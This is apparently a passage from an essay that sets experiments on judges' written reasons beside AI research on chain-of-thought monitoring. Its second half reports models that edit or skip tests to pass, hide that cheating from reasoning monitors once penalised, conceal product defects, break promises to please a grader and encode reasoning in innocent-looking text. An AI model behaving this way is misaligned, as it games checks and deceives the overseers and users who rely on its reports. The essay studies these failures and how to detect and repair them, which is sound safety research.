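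Some judges say that a bad decision "won't write." Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested this claim in three studies with serving Chinese judges.

In his first study, Liu gave some judges information designed to make them dislike a defendant. He told some of the judges to write down their reasons before deciding the case and let the others decide straight away. The information had significantly less effect on the decisions of the judges who wrote first. This is evidence of correction, because the decisions themselves changed.

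In the second study, Liu made judges wait and think before deciding, which reduced the bias by a similar amount. Writing may therefore work mainly by slowing judges down, in which case a busy court could get much of the benefit without written opinions. But writing and waiting may reduce bias for different reasons, since writing may help a judge notice a flaw in an argument, while waiting may just calm the judge down.

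In the third study, judges' bias grew stronger when they left the writing of the reasons to someone else, much as American judges leave it to clerks. Posner's doubts about delegation were mostly about how clerks behave, but Liu's result suggests that it also affects the judge, perhaps by reassuring her that someone will find a justification.

The order in which judges reach a decision and work out their reasons seems to matter a great deal. Judges in the generals' experiment knew from the start that they would have to give reasons, and they had most of an hour to think. But they entered their decision and reasons together at the end, and nothing stopped them from settling on a result early and reading the file with that result in mind. Having to give reasons may have reduced the influence of the general's character, but Spamann and Klöhn had no comparison group of judges who didn't have to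 give them, so the experiment can't show whether it did. It clearly did not remove that influence in the American sample.

A trial judge may write a draft before she has made up her mind, as Liu's first group did. In other cases she announces the sentence in court and writes the opinion afterwards, too late for the writing to change much. Frank's check works best when she can still easily abandon her conclusion.

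A Swedish experiment found a much weaker effect. For *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) wrote to all 667 professional judges in Sweden's municipal courts and to 738 lay judges, members of the public who sit alongside them. The letter described an assault witness who had recently served two years in prison for weapons offences, and asked whether his conviction made him less credible. Some recipients first had to write down reasons why it might and might not.

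Of the professional judges who answered without writing reasons, 24 per cent held the conviction against the witness, and 5 per cent did so clearly or strongly. Of those who wrote reasons first, 21 per cent held it against him, and none did so clearly or strongly. Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87 per cent probability that writing reasons reduced the weight judges gave the conviction, which they call weak evidence. Among lay judges, 37 per cent held it against him without writing reasons and 38 per cent after writing them, so writing made almost no difference.

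There was little bias to remove, which limits how large any improvement could be. The two groups may also have differed. Only 96 professional judges returned the version that asked for reasons, compared with 143 for the shorter one, probably because the longer version took more time. If hurried judges threw it away, those who returned it may already have been more careful, and that could explain all of the small improvement.

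Other research suggests that the effect of giving reasons depends on the type of bias. Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, tested two procedures that American agencies must use when making regulations. One is giving reasons in words, and the other is cost-benefit analysis, in which the agency lists a rule's good and bad effects and puts numbers on them where it can. The participants were a nationally representative sample of the American public, not officials.

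Chen and Libgober looked at three biases: people react differently to the same outcome when it is described as a loss instead of a gain, pay too little attention to the size of a benefit or cost, and prefer a policy when they believe their own party proposed it. Giving reasons helped people take size into account but had almost no effect on partisanship. Cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, reduced support for policies that the experimenters attributed to the participant's own party. The improvement seemed to come from attempting the analysis, even if people did it badly.

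Their explanation is that a procedure corrects a bias only if it interrupts the thinking that produces it. Partisanship changes how people weigh evidence, so a partisan who has to give reasons finds plenty that seem good to her. But listing costs and benefits makes her consider some of the opposing evidence. Asking for reasons may interrupt an emotional reaction more easily, which would fit Liu's finding about judges who had learned to dislike a defendant.

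If this carries over to judges, having to give reasons would help most with a passing dislike of a beard and least with settled views about punishment, the kind of influence that the party gap in federal sentences suggests. It would also help to require the judge to explain why the lower guideline range would not be enough, rather than just to explain the sentence, because she would then have to consider the other side. This is an inference from experiments with the public, and none of these studies tested it on judges.

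A judge may depart from a rule because following it would be unjust, and the car accident experiment suggests that federal judges do. Most of this work nevertheless treats any departure from the law as an error to remove. Katz and Zamir call a case hard if the formal rule and fairness favor different results. They designed their four preregistered experiments around such cases because earlier studies of reason-giving had looked at biases instead. In a hard case, having to write reasons might make a judge apply a damages cap that she would otherwise have ignored. Whether that improves the decision depends on whether one thinks the victim should have been paid in full.

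### Who will read the reasons

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments to others. This expectation made people think more carefully and self-critically mainly when they learned about it before forming an opinion and were unsure what the audience thought. It also helped if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, cared about accuracy, and cared more about how people reached a decision than about which decision they reached.

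People who know what view their audience holds tend to adopt that view rather than think the question through, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they have done. Requiring reasons can therefore improve either the decision or just the excuses for it, depending on whether people learn of the requirement before or after they decide.

An appeals court meets several of these conditions. The panel is well informed, has the authority to ask for reasons, and often reviews how the judge reached a decision rather than the result. A trial judge also knows from the start that the loser may appeal, and she can't know which three judges will hear the case, though she may be able to guess the court's politics. But if the hunch Hutcheson described comes early, she has committed herself before she starts to write, even though she knew an appeal was possible.

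None of the experiments with judges described here tested this with a real threat of reversal. Zenker and colleagues list review by a higher court among the possible remedies for bias, but the remedy they tested was writing reasons. In the generals' case, the judges themselves played the appeals court. Liu's studies varied the writing and the waiting. These experiments provide evidence about how putting reasons into words affects a judge, but only indirect evidence about how she is affected by the fear that someone will reject them.

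The cases are also artificial. Judges usually have more time for an important case, and several in the experiment objected to the deadline. One who upheld the Croat's conviction wrote that the outcome could have been completely different with normal time for review. The fate of a fictional general matters less to a judge than that of a real defendant in her courtroom. She may take less care in the exercise, or her feelings about the defendant may influence her less.

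Researchers can experiment on real judgments in a few situations. *Trial by Internet*, a randomised field experiment, found that Wikipedia influences judges' legal reasoning. Researchers can vary what an encyclopedia contains without harming a litigant, but they could not ethically take away some defendants' right to appeal just to see whether judges become harsher.

A laboratory version would need four groups of judges, to test cases with and without the beard, each with and without the prospect of a review that could count against them. If the beard added 20 long sentences per hundred when nobody reviewed the decision and none when somebody did, researchers would need nearly 800 judges for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If review only halved the beard's effect, they would need more than 3,000. The seven-country study had 299 judges, even with researchers from several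 universities and help from judicial academies on four continents.

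## Experiments that penalise undesired reasoning in AI models

Testing whether the prospect of review changes judges' decisions would take hundreds of judges, but the same test is much easier to run with a language model. Researchers can train two copies of a model on the same tasks, penalise one for reasoning that a monitor flags, and count how often each copy cheats. To interpret the result, they need some idea of how much models leave out of their reasoning without such a penalty.

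### The gap before any penalty

Researchers can test whether a model states its actual grounds by planting a hint and checking whether the model reports using it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as the cause, and another model checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

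The five hints that added text to the question changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was not reliably higher for larger models, but it varied considerably with the kind of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Acknowledged |
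|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models were most open about the hints that came closest to cheating. This openness helps a monitor that looks for misconduct, but a penalty for undesired reasoning would discourage it.

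The lowest figure in the table may be too low, because models sometimes change an answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and models still switched to it 186 times. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were accidental, and no chain of thought mentioned the hint in those cases, the rate for the remaining switches would be about 50 per cent.

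Young cites much lower figures from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25 per cent of the hints that changed its answer and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 per cent. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8 per cent, but does not present this as progress, because the newer hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since 2025, and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. Classifying Young's own data by a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent.

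Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody plants a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) put 4,834 pairs of opposite questions to 15 models. One pair asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning in one that India is in the northern hemisphere. It wrongly answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 attempts, arguing in one that places on different continents are not south of each other in any practical sense.

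Either argument might pass on its own, and the problem shows only when the two are compared, as with the opinions in the beard experiment. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did far worse on one question than the other and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type. By this measure, 13 per cent of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering. The researchers acknowledge that some of these cases may have an innocent cause, since reversing a question may lead a model to recall different facts.

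Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated reasoning thus seems to leave out its actual grounds in one test and to be almost perfectly faithful in the other. Because the gap between a model's stated and actual reasoning has no single value, a study of penalties needs to compare the penalised model with an unpenalised copy on the same test.

### A monitor that only watches

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) is the founding study of penalising undesired reasoning. It gives the full account of OpenAI's coding experiments, which began with a monitor that had no influence on the reward.

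During training, the model, OpenAI's most advanced at the time, found two ways to cheat that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. Both leave recognisable traces in the code, so the researchers could search for these afterwards and count how many instances of cheating the monitor, GPT-4o, had caught.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both together |
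|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Reasoning and actions | 93% | 97% | 95% |

Reading the reasoning did not cause many more false alarms. About 77 per cent of flags from the monitor that read both reasoning and actions were for one of these two cheats, compared with 81 per cent for the monitor that read only actions. Both monitors were more accurate than these figures suggest, because some of the other flags were for different kinds of misconduct.

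The 95 per cent figure covers only two known cheats. The monitor had flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them, so its score on that cheat overstates how well it would detect an unknown one. Baker and colleagues report finding few cheats that the monitor had missed, but they had not searched systematically.

When Baker and colleagues learned of a cheat, they fixed the flaw that allowed it, and the cheating rate dropped quickly. Even fixing flaws may put slight pressure on the reasoning, because it removes only the cheats that a monitor can see. They found no evidence of such an effect.

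### Adding the penalty

They then trained a less advanced model on coding tasks that made cheating easy to measure. The model could edit the tests, although they had instructed it not to. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if the program passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. This check does not depend on the model's written reasoning. It misses other kinds of cheating, so the count is a minimum.

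One copy of the model earned its reward by passing the tests. The other did too, but lost the whole reward if the monitor flagged it. The monitor was again GPT-4o, but this time Baker and colleagues showed it only the chain of thought, not the actions, to isolate the effect of the pressure on the reasoning text.

The unpenalised copy of the model cheated more and more as training went on, and wrote openly about it. By the middle of training, the same monitor caught almost every case because the model had become more explicit.

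The penalised copy solved more tasks honestly than the unpenalised one and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to near zero. In its chain of thought for one attempt, the model considered several sensible repairs and which functions to check. It then changed a test to pass whatever the program did.

The penalty therefore led the model to correct some of its cheating and hide some of it. The penalty very probably caused the penalised copy's silence, because the unpenalised copy disclosed nearly all its cheating on the same tasks.

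### Why the penalty helped at first

Early in training, the penalised copy produced more honest solutions than the unpenalised one without cheating more. A hypothetical example shows why this is likely. Suppose the model passes the tests in 100 attempts, 40 by honest repairs and 60 by cheating. It mentions nearly all its cheats in its reasoning, so the monitor flags 57 of them. That leaves 43 rewarded attempts, of which 40 are honest. At this stage, the penalty does roughly what its designers wanted, because cheating and writing about it almost always occur together.

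The three unflagged cheats receive as much reward as honest repairs. An honest repair requires finding the fault in that particular program, while editing a test works on almost any task. As training continues, cheating without mentioning it can therefore spread from three attempts in a hundred to many more.

Baker and colleagues compared this with using the monitor as a filter. They let each copy attempt a task up to 32 times and took the first attempt that the monitor accepted. A filter also lets some cheats through, but it does not train the model to produce more of them. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating among the accepted solutions began to rise quickly for the penalised copy but stayed low for the unpenalised one.

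By the middle of training, the unpenalised copy was cheating so much, and so openly, that often not one solution in 32 attempts passed the filter. The penalised copy could always produce one that passed, though many of its accepted solutions were cheats.

### Why the change is hard to see

A developer who watches only the monitor cannot tell whether a model has stopped cheating or learned to hide it. Apart from false alarms, the share of attempts that the monitor flags is roughly the cheating rate multiplied by the monitor's recall. Suppose a model cheats in 60 per cent of attempts and the monitor catches 95 per cent of the cheating, so it flags 57 per cent of attempts. After training with a penalty, it flags 0.6 per cent. The model may now cheat in 0.6 per cent of attempts and reveal it every time, or it may cheat in 30 per cent and reveal it in one case out of fifty. The developer cannot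 use the tests to distinguish these cases, because the model passes them in both.

Baker and colleagues could tell whether a model had stopped cheating or was hiding it only because their tasks had a separate measure of cheating. With such a measure, a developer could stop training before hidden cheating becomes common and keep the early gains. Complex work may have no such measure, so the researchers suggest that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought and reserve it for monitoring, even if the resulting model performs slightly worse.

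The monitor with near-zero recall could not see the model editing the tests. A monitor with access to the code would probably have caught many of these crude cheats, but it is uncertain how many, because the action-only monitor in the first experiment missed 40 per cent of the instances of two cheats that a simple text search could find. Baker and colleagues did not test a penalty based on both the reasoning and the actions. Such a penalty might remove the crude cheats, or it might favour cheats that are hard to recognise in the code as well as in the reasoning.

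A monitor can fail because the text lacks the relevant information or because the monitor cannot understand it. If a better monitor succeeds on the same text, the information was there, but if every monitor fails, the cause remains uncertain. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues more generally that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa. In one of its tests, a monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint had changed, although the researchers could not verify that the reasoning was faithful. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* reports that models under training pressure can also learn to encode reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

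### Looking at activations instead of text

Outside researchers could not repeat OpenAI's experiment exactly, because it used the company's private models and training system. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reproduced the effect on open models in two settings. The model could earn the reward honestly in the first, where it wrote short programs, but only by cheating in the second. In both settings, when the model was rewarded for passing the task and satisfying the monitor together, it kept cheating while its reasoning looked harmless.

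The result in the first setting is more troubling because the model that wrote short programs could have satisfied both parts of the reward by doing honest work and describing it truthfully. The framework of Kaufmann and colleagues predicts disguise when only cheating is rewarded, but here an available honest solution did not prevent it, perhaps because training reinforces whichever successful method the model finds first or most often.

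The researchers then examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They used linear probes, which add up these numbers with fixed weights and classify the total as cheating or honest. After training changed what the models wrote, the text monitor no longer caught most of the cheating, but probes on activations from the same stretch of reasoning still did.

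The title's claim that the model "still knows" goes further than this evidence supports. A probe can detect anything that tends to accompany cheating, so its success does not prove that the model uses the information. The reward penalised only the text, and if developers added the probe to the reward, training might teach the model to evade the probe too.

Other groups have also found that pressure from a monitor can make reasoning less informative. Besides the study by Baker and colleagues, Yan and Hewitt cite four other studies with this finding, by Skaf, Drori, Zolkowski and Hadida, each with co-authors.

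### When nobody grades the reasoning

A chain of thought may not be informative even when training neither rewards nor penalises it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models only for correct answers and measured two properties of their reasoning before and after training.

The first was how much the answer depended on the reasoning. They cut the chain of thought off after its first k pieces, made the model answer at once, and noted the probability p(k) of the answer it eventually gave. If the full chain has n pieces, the score is

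score = average over k of D(p(k), p(n))

where D measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. A score near zero means that the model was as sure of its answer at the start of the reasoning as at the end. The second property was whether the reasoning pointed clearly to the answer. Another model guessed the answer from the reasoning, once with the question and once without it, after the researchers had deleted the answer from the text. If the two guesses agreed, the reasoning was sufficient by itself.

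For a model with three billion parameters, dependence on the reasoning fell in 19 of 40 tasks and sufficiency fell in 17. Both scores rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. The results show that better answers often come without better reasoning, but not that rewarding answers generally damages reasoning, since neither score fell in a majority of tasks.

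In 18 tasks the first score ended below 0.1, which means the model had practically settled on its answer before it wrote any reasons, much as Hutcheson described judges doing. Yu and colleagues checked this by training the model to answer without reasoning. Where both scores had ended low, answering directly was about 5 percentage points more accurate. In the other tasks, reasoning improved accuracy by about 18 points.

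These models had no monitor to evade. Their reasoning was uninformative because they could learn the tasks without writing anything more useful, and the reward did not encourage them to. Training can reward informative reasoning directly, but ordinary training usually does not.

Other studies found similar effects. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that rewarding accuracy often made reasoning less faithful in models that interpret images. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning can raise the reward while models under-report the shortcuts they take. Young writes that in the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

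A flawed reward makes the problem worse, as Yan and Hewitt's low detection rates showed. In some of their coding runs, the chain of thought shrank to phrases such as "Output code", like a judgment that gives almost no reasons. A stronger monitor helped only when the chain of thought contained evidence of a hack. In the task where the model learned to favour responses from Gemini, the stronger monitor caught no more hacks, because the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

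Yan and Hewitt also tested whether monitorability was low because the prompt contradicted the reward. They removed the word limit from the prompt, so that a long answer no longer broke an instruction. Monitorability stayed low, averaging 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 with the limit.

Baker and colleagues' unpenalised model also had a flawed reward, yet it stated almost every cheat in its reasoning. The kind of cheating probably explains the difference. A model that edits tests has to decide which file to change and how, and it tends to work this out in writing, whereas most of the hacks in Yan and Hewitt's study needed no plan. A monitor that reads reasoning is therefore most useful against misconduct that takes some thought.

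Training a model to change its final answers may also change its reasoning. Yan and Hewitt credit Drori and colleagues with the explanation that the same model writes both texts, so training that changes one can change the other. Baker and colleagues had raised the same possibility. A company that trains a model to sound harmless to users may also make the model's private reasoning sound harmless.

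### Learning what the grader wants

Even a real reduction in cheating may not last if it comes from reward-seeking, the habit of working out what will score well and doing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training.

The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, a grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders want honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate an example.

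Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though it needed that tool to finish its coding task.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This is the vary-and-compare test applied to the model's belief about its reviewer. Changing that belief shifted the early version's results by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The late version kept its promises mainly when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though the company's leaders supposedly wanted the task finished in that case. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

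The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Most of the 78-point gap therefore comes from the documents that made it more honest. The model's conduct can improve a great deal, but the improvement would last only as long as the model believed that a grader was rewarding honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as whether code should have single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader when its preference conflicted with that of users, company leaders or an invented European law. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. Training apparently made the model more responsive to its grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

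Models that had learned to cheat on tests during training showed the same tendency. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15.

The chain of thought often, but not always, revealed this concern with the grader. In tests designed to elicit the concern, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in their chain of thought in 30 to 32 per cent of attempts and took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 of every 100 attempts, the model took such actions without writing about the grader.

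Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from Anthropic's activation monitors. In about 5 per cent of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, the activations showed signs of awareness of a grader even though neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. This suggests that the model had been using the information, and it is stronger evidence than a probe alone can provide.

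Learning about a monitor can make a model's deception harder to detect, even without any penalty. In an experiment by Haskins and colleagues, which *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) repeated, a model first learned to conceal product defects from the customers of an invented company. It then read documents describing a monitor that checks the model's reasoning for signs of concealment. The model went on concealing defects, but the monitor caught it much less often. In the repeat, the monitor caught 39.5 per cent of the deceptive answers.

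Højmark and colleagues did not penalise any reasoning, so their study is only indirect evidence about monitor penalties. It covers one training run, mostly on short coding tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the model in unintended ways. The researchers had to adjust the method repeatedly before it gave reliable results, so finding no effect in another model would not prove that that model ignores its grader.

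### Simple cheats, coding tasks and few models

Baker and colleagues studied a very simple cheat. A model can edit a test without planning the edit in writing, so it loses little by leaving the plan out of its reasoning. A cheat with many steps may be much harder to carry out while writing innocent-looking reasoning. Baker and colleagues expect this difficulty to shrink as models improve, because larger models can do more work internally for each word they write. Today's models are far more capable than the one they trained, and their experiment does not show how quickly a current model would learn to hide a complex cheat.

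Most of the experiments also involve code or short questions, because researchers can check the results automatically. Without that check, they could not have detected that models were hiding their reasoning. It is harder to establish whether the same thing happens when a model gives medical advice or writes a research report, because there is often no original set of tests that researchers can restore to check the work.

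The experiments also cover few models. Baker and colleagues penalised one model with one monitor, and Yu and colleagues used models with at most seven billion parameters. The best-known evidence from larger commercial training runs comes from companies that graded reasoning by accident.

Finally, the monitor in the original experiment was not updated during training to catch the cheats it had missed, while the model had thousands of attempts at satisfying it. A developer could make the monitor harder to fool by regularly checking some of the accepted solutions by hand and updating the monitor after finding a cheat. The experiment did not test whether this would lead the model to cheat less or only to hide its cheating better.

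## Experiments that keep or restore the link between reasoning and behaviour

Several research groups reward reasoning that helps a reader predict what the model will do next, even if it will cheat, instead of penalising what the model admits. This has mostly worked so far, which suggests that not all pressure on reasoning leads to disguise, although the tasks were artificial and many of the models were small.

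### A reward for informative reasoning

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the same repair. In one, it writes that it will print the answers the tests expect, then writes a program that does so. In the other three, it plans a real repair. The developers calculate how likely the model was to write this cheating program after each of the four chains of thought. Say the probability is 40 per cent after the program's own chain of thought and 4 per cent after each of the others, an average of 13 per cent. The program is about three times as likely after its own reasoning as on average, so the developers reward that reasoning. If all four chains of thought had been the same innocent paragraph, the program would have been equally likely after each, and the reward would have been zero.

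Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proposed this reward. For an output o that followed the prompt x and the chain of thought z, it is

reward = [log p(o | x, z) − log (average over k of p(o | x, zₖ))] / length of o

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the output, and the zₖ are the chains of thought from all attempts at the same prompt, including z. Averaged over many attempts, the part in square brackets estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output when the prompt is already known. The calculation uses no monitor and no record of which attempts cheated, and a plan to cheat can receive as much reward as a plan to do the work.

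Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information the reasoning carries about whether the model cheated. But the reward increases the information the reasoning carries about the whole output, not only about cheating. A chain of thought might reveal the names of a program's variables but nothing about whether the program works. The model might also develop a private code, writing "check the inputs first" before honest programs and "first check the inputs" before cheating ones. The difference would show up in the model's own probabilities, but a monitor would probably miss it.

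A model could also use a cruder trick and copy its answer into the reasoning. To test for this, Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on difficult science questions and told it that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8 to 55.1 per cent, but the information estimate rose by only about a quarter. Repeating an answer adds little reward if the other attempts reach the same answer, because their reasoning predicts it too.

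### Adding the reward to a monitor penalty

The main experiments used models with seven billion parameters and three tasks with flawed rewards. In the coding task, the model could see two tests, while a hidden third checked whether the program worked. The second task was a set of hard mathematics problems in which any negative number counted as correct. In the third, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. A translation earned the reward if it compiled, even if it had lost the original meaning. To make sure the models would find some of these flaws, Anwar and colleagues first trained the coding model on examples of cheating and told the mathematics model that negative answers earned a higher reward.

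| Task | Measure | Task reward only | With monitor penalty | With penalty and information reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Hacking | 95.7% | 72.0% | 11.9% |
| Coding | Monitor correct | 92.5% | 28.5% | 88.9% |
| Mathematics problems | Hacking | 99.1% | 96.9% | 1.3% |
| Mathematics problems | Monitor correct | 31.9% | 6.4% | 94.3% |
| Translation into Lean | Hacking | 85.1% | 98.4% | 25.8% |
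| Translation into Lean | Monitor correct | 16.0% | 0.8% | 51.2% |

On both mathematical tasks, the monitor missed most of the hacking even without a penalty on the reasoning. The models wrote what looked like genuine attempts, with correct steps, and then gave an output that exploited the flaw. The penalty made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. Anwar and colleagues write that the information estimate also fell further on all three, but their final figures show this only for the mathematics problems.

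Adding the information reward cut hacking sharply, although nothing in that reward favours honest work. This is probably because the monitor penalises open cheating, while hidden cheating earns less of the information reward because the reasoning doesn't predict it. An honest program with a truthful account avoids the penalty and earns the information reward. In the coding task, 71 per cent of programs passed all three tests, close to the 78 per cent the model reached when its reward included the hidden test.

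The monitor's accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a monitor that never flagged anything would have scored higher. Only 1.3 per cent of attempts were hacks, so such a monitor would have been right 98.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 94.3 per cent in the table. In the Lean task, it would have been right 74 per cent of the time, compared with the actual monitor's 51 per cent. These figures show that the models cheated less, but not that the monitor could catch the remaining cheating.

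Developers could instead reward reasoning whenever it leads the monitor to the right verdict. This reduced hacking even more in the coding and Lean tasks, to about 6 per cent in each. But it requires knowing which attempts cheated, and developers who know that can penalise the cheating directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a follow-up by much of the same team, cites work by MacDermott and colleagues in which such rewards produced only limited and inconsistent gains.

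The information reward was much less reliable when no honest approach could satisfy every part of the reward. In one test, a three-billion-parameter model had to solve simple equations while writing reasoning that convinced a monitor it would get them wrong. Without the information reward, the model left out steps, and it solved almost 60 per cent of the equations even though the monitor rejected nearly every chain of thought.

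With the information reward, the model stopped fooling the monitor in one of five runs. In three others it still sometimes fooled the monitor, for instance by writing mistakes into its reasoning and ignoring them in the answer. In the last run, where the monitor had instructions to tolerate missing steps, the model wrote reasoning that the monitor could not decode. That run had the highest information estimate, though the model could no longer do the task. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the reward with another model's probabilities, so that a private code would earn no reward, but they did not test this.

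### Repairing a model that hides its cheating

Developers may discover only after training that a model has learned to disguise its reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tests whether they can still undo this. The researchers trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model to pass the visible coding tests and evade a monitor, and kept the copy that hacked most. They then trained it further with the information reward, and no longer rewarded it for passing the tests or evading the monitor. Chains of thought already in the most informative quarter earned no extra reward for becoming more informative, which concentrated the training on the least informative ones.

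The researchers also limited how far the outputs that follow a given chain of thought could shift. Without this limit, a model could make its reasoning more informative by changing which programs follow the same words. For example, a phrase that used to precede honest programs could come to signal a particular cheat. With the limit, the model loses reward if the same prompt and reasoning now lead to very different programs. The words therefore roughly keep their old meaning, and the model has to make its reasoning more informative mainly by choosing other words.

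| Model | Hacking | Passed all tests | Hacks the monitor caught | False alarms on other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward, no limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward with limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The model without a limit hacked least, but mostly produced programs that failed in ordinary ways. Its monitor was also less useful, raising 132 correct alarms and 435 false ones over all runs, compared with 369 correct and 108 false with the limit.

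Even with the limit, the monitor missed more than 60 per cent of the remaining hacks. Undetected hacks fell from about 85 per 100 attempts to about 17, a large improvement but still far too many to rely on the monitor alone. The test covered 192 short programming problems, and the share of hacks the monitor caught varied considerably between the five training runs. The researchers did not test whether the improvement survives further training or a renewed monitor penalty.

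### Revelation and replacement

Reasoning can become more informative in two ways, which *Monitorability Is Trainable* calls revelation and replacement. Under revelation, the model keeps cheating but describes the cheat, while under replacement it stops cheating and describes the honest work it now does. For the judge, revelation would mean admitting the beard's influence, and replacement would mean dropping the two extra years. The information reward favours neither, so a rise in monitorability alone doesn't show whether a model behaves better or is only more candid.

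To find out which had happened, the researchers swapped the models' reasoning. The model that hid its cheating solved 12.0 per cent of the problems when it wrote code from its own reasoning, and 47.6 per cent when it used the repaired model's reasoning. The repaired model solved 48.2 per cent from that same reasoning. The unrepaired model could already turn good reasoning into working programs but rarely wrote such reasoning. This is strong evidence of replacement, and it fits Liu's finding that judges decided with less bias when they wrote their reasons first.

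Training probably also exposed some cheats that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The number of cheats the monitor caught rose from about one in every hundred attempts to about ten. If training had only removed hidden cheats, that number would have stayed the same.

The evidence is harder to interpret for the customer-service model that had learned to deny product defects. Training with the limit reduced denials from 55.6 to 24.5 per cent of the cases with a defect, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5 to 93.1 per cent. The monitor therefore caught about 22 denials per hundred such cases before training and 23 after, so the training may mainly have removed the denials that the monitor used to miss. But the share caught rose just as much in the scenarios where the model lied both before and after training, which suggests that training also led the model to reveal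 some lies it would previously have hidden from the monitor.

Training without the limit worked better in this setting and eliminated the denials. The limit applies to change from the version of the model that concealed defects, so it may have preserved some of that version's behaviour. With the limit, denials fell to 14.1 per cent after 500 steps but rose again by step 700, and results differed widely between runs. Developers who use the method would therefore have to choose the limit and the stopping point carefully, perhaps without a reliable count of lies.

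The same method can also restore some of the reasoning that a model leaves out when developers reward brevity. A length penalty reduced gpt-oss-120b's average monitorability score on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48, on a scale from 0 to 4. The information reward recovered 56 per cent of that loss and kept 80 per cent of the reduction in length.

### Training models to admit what influenced them

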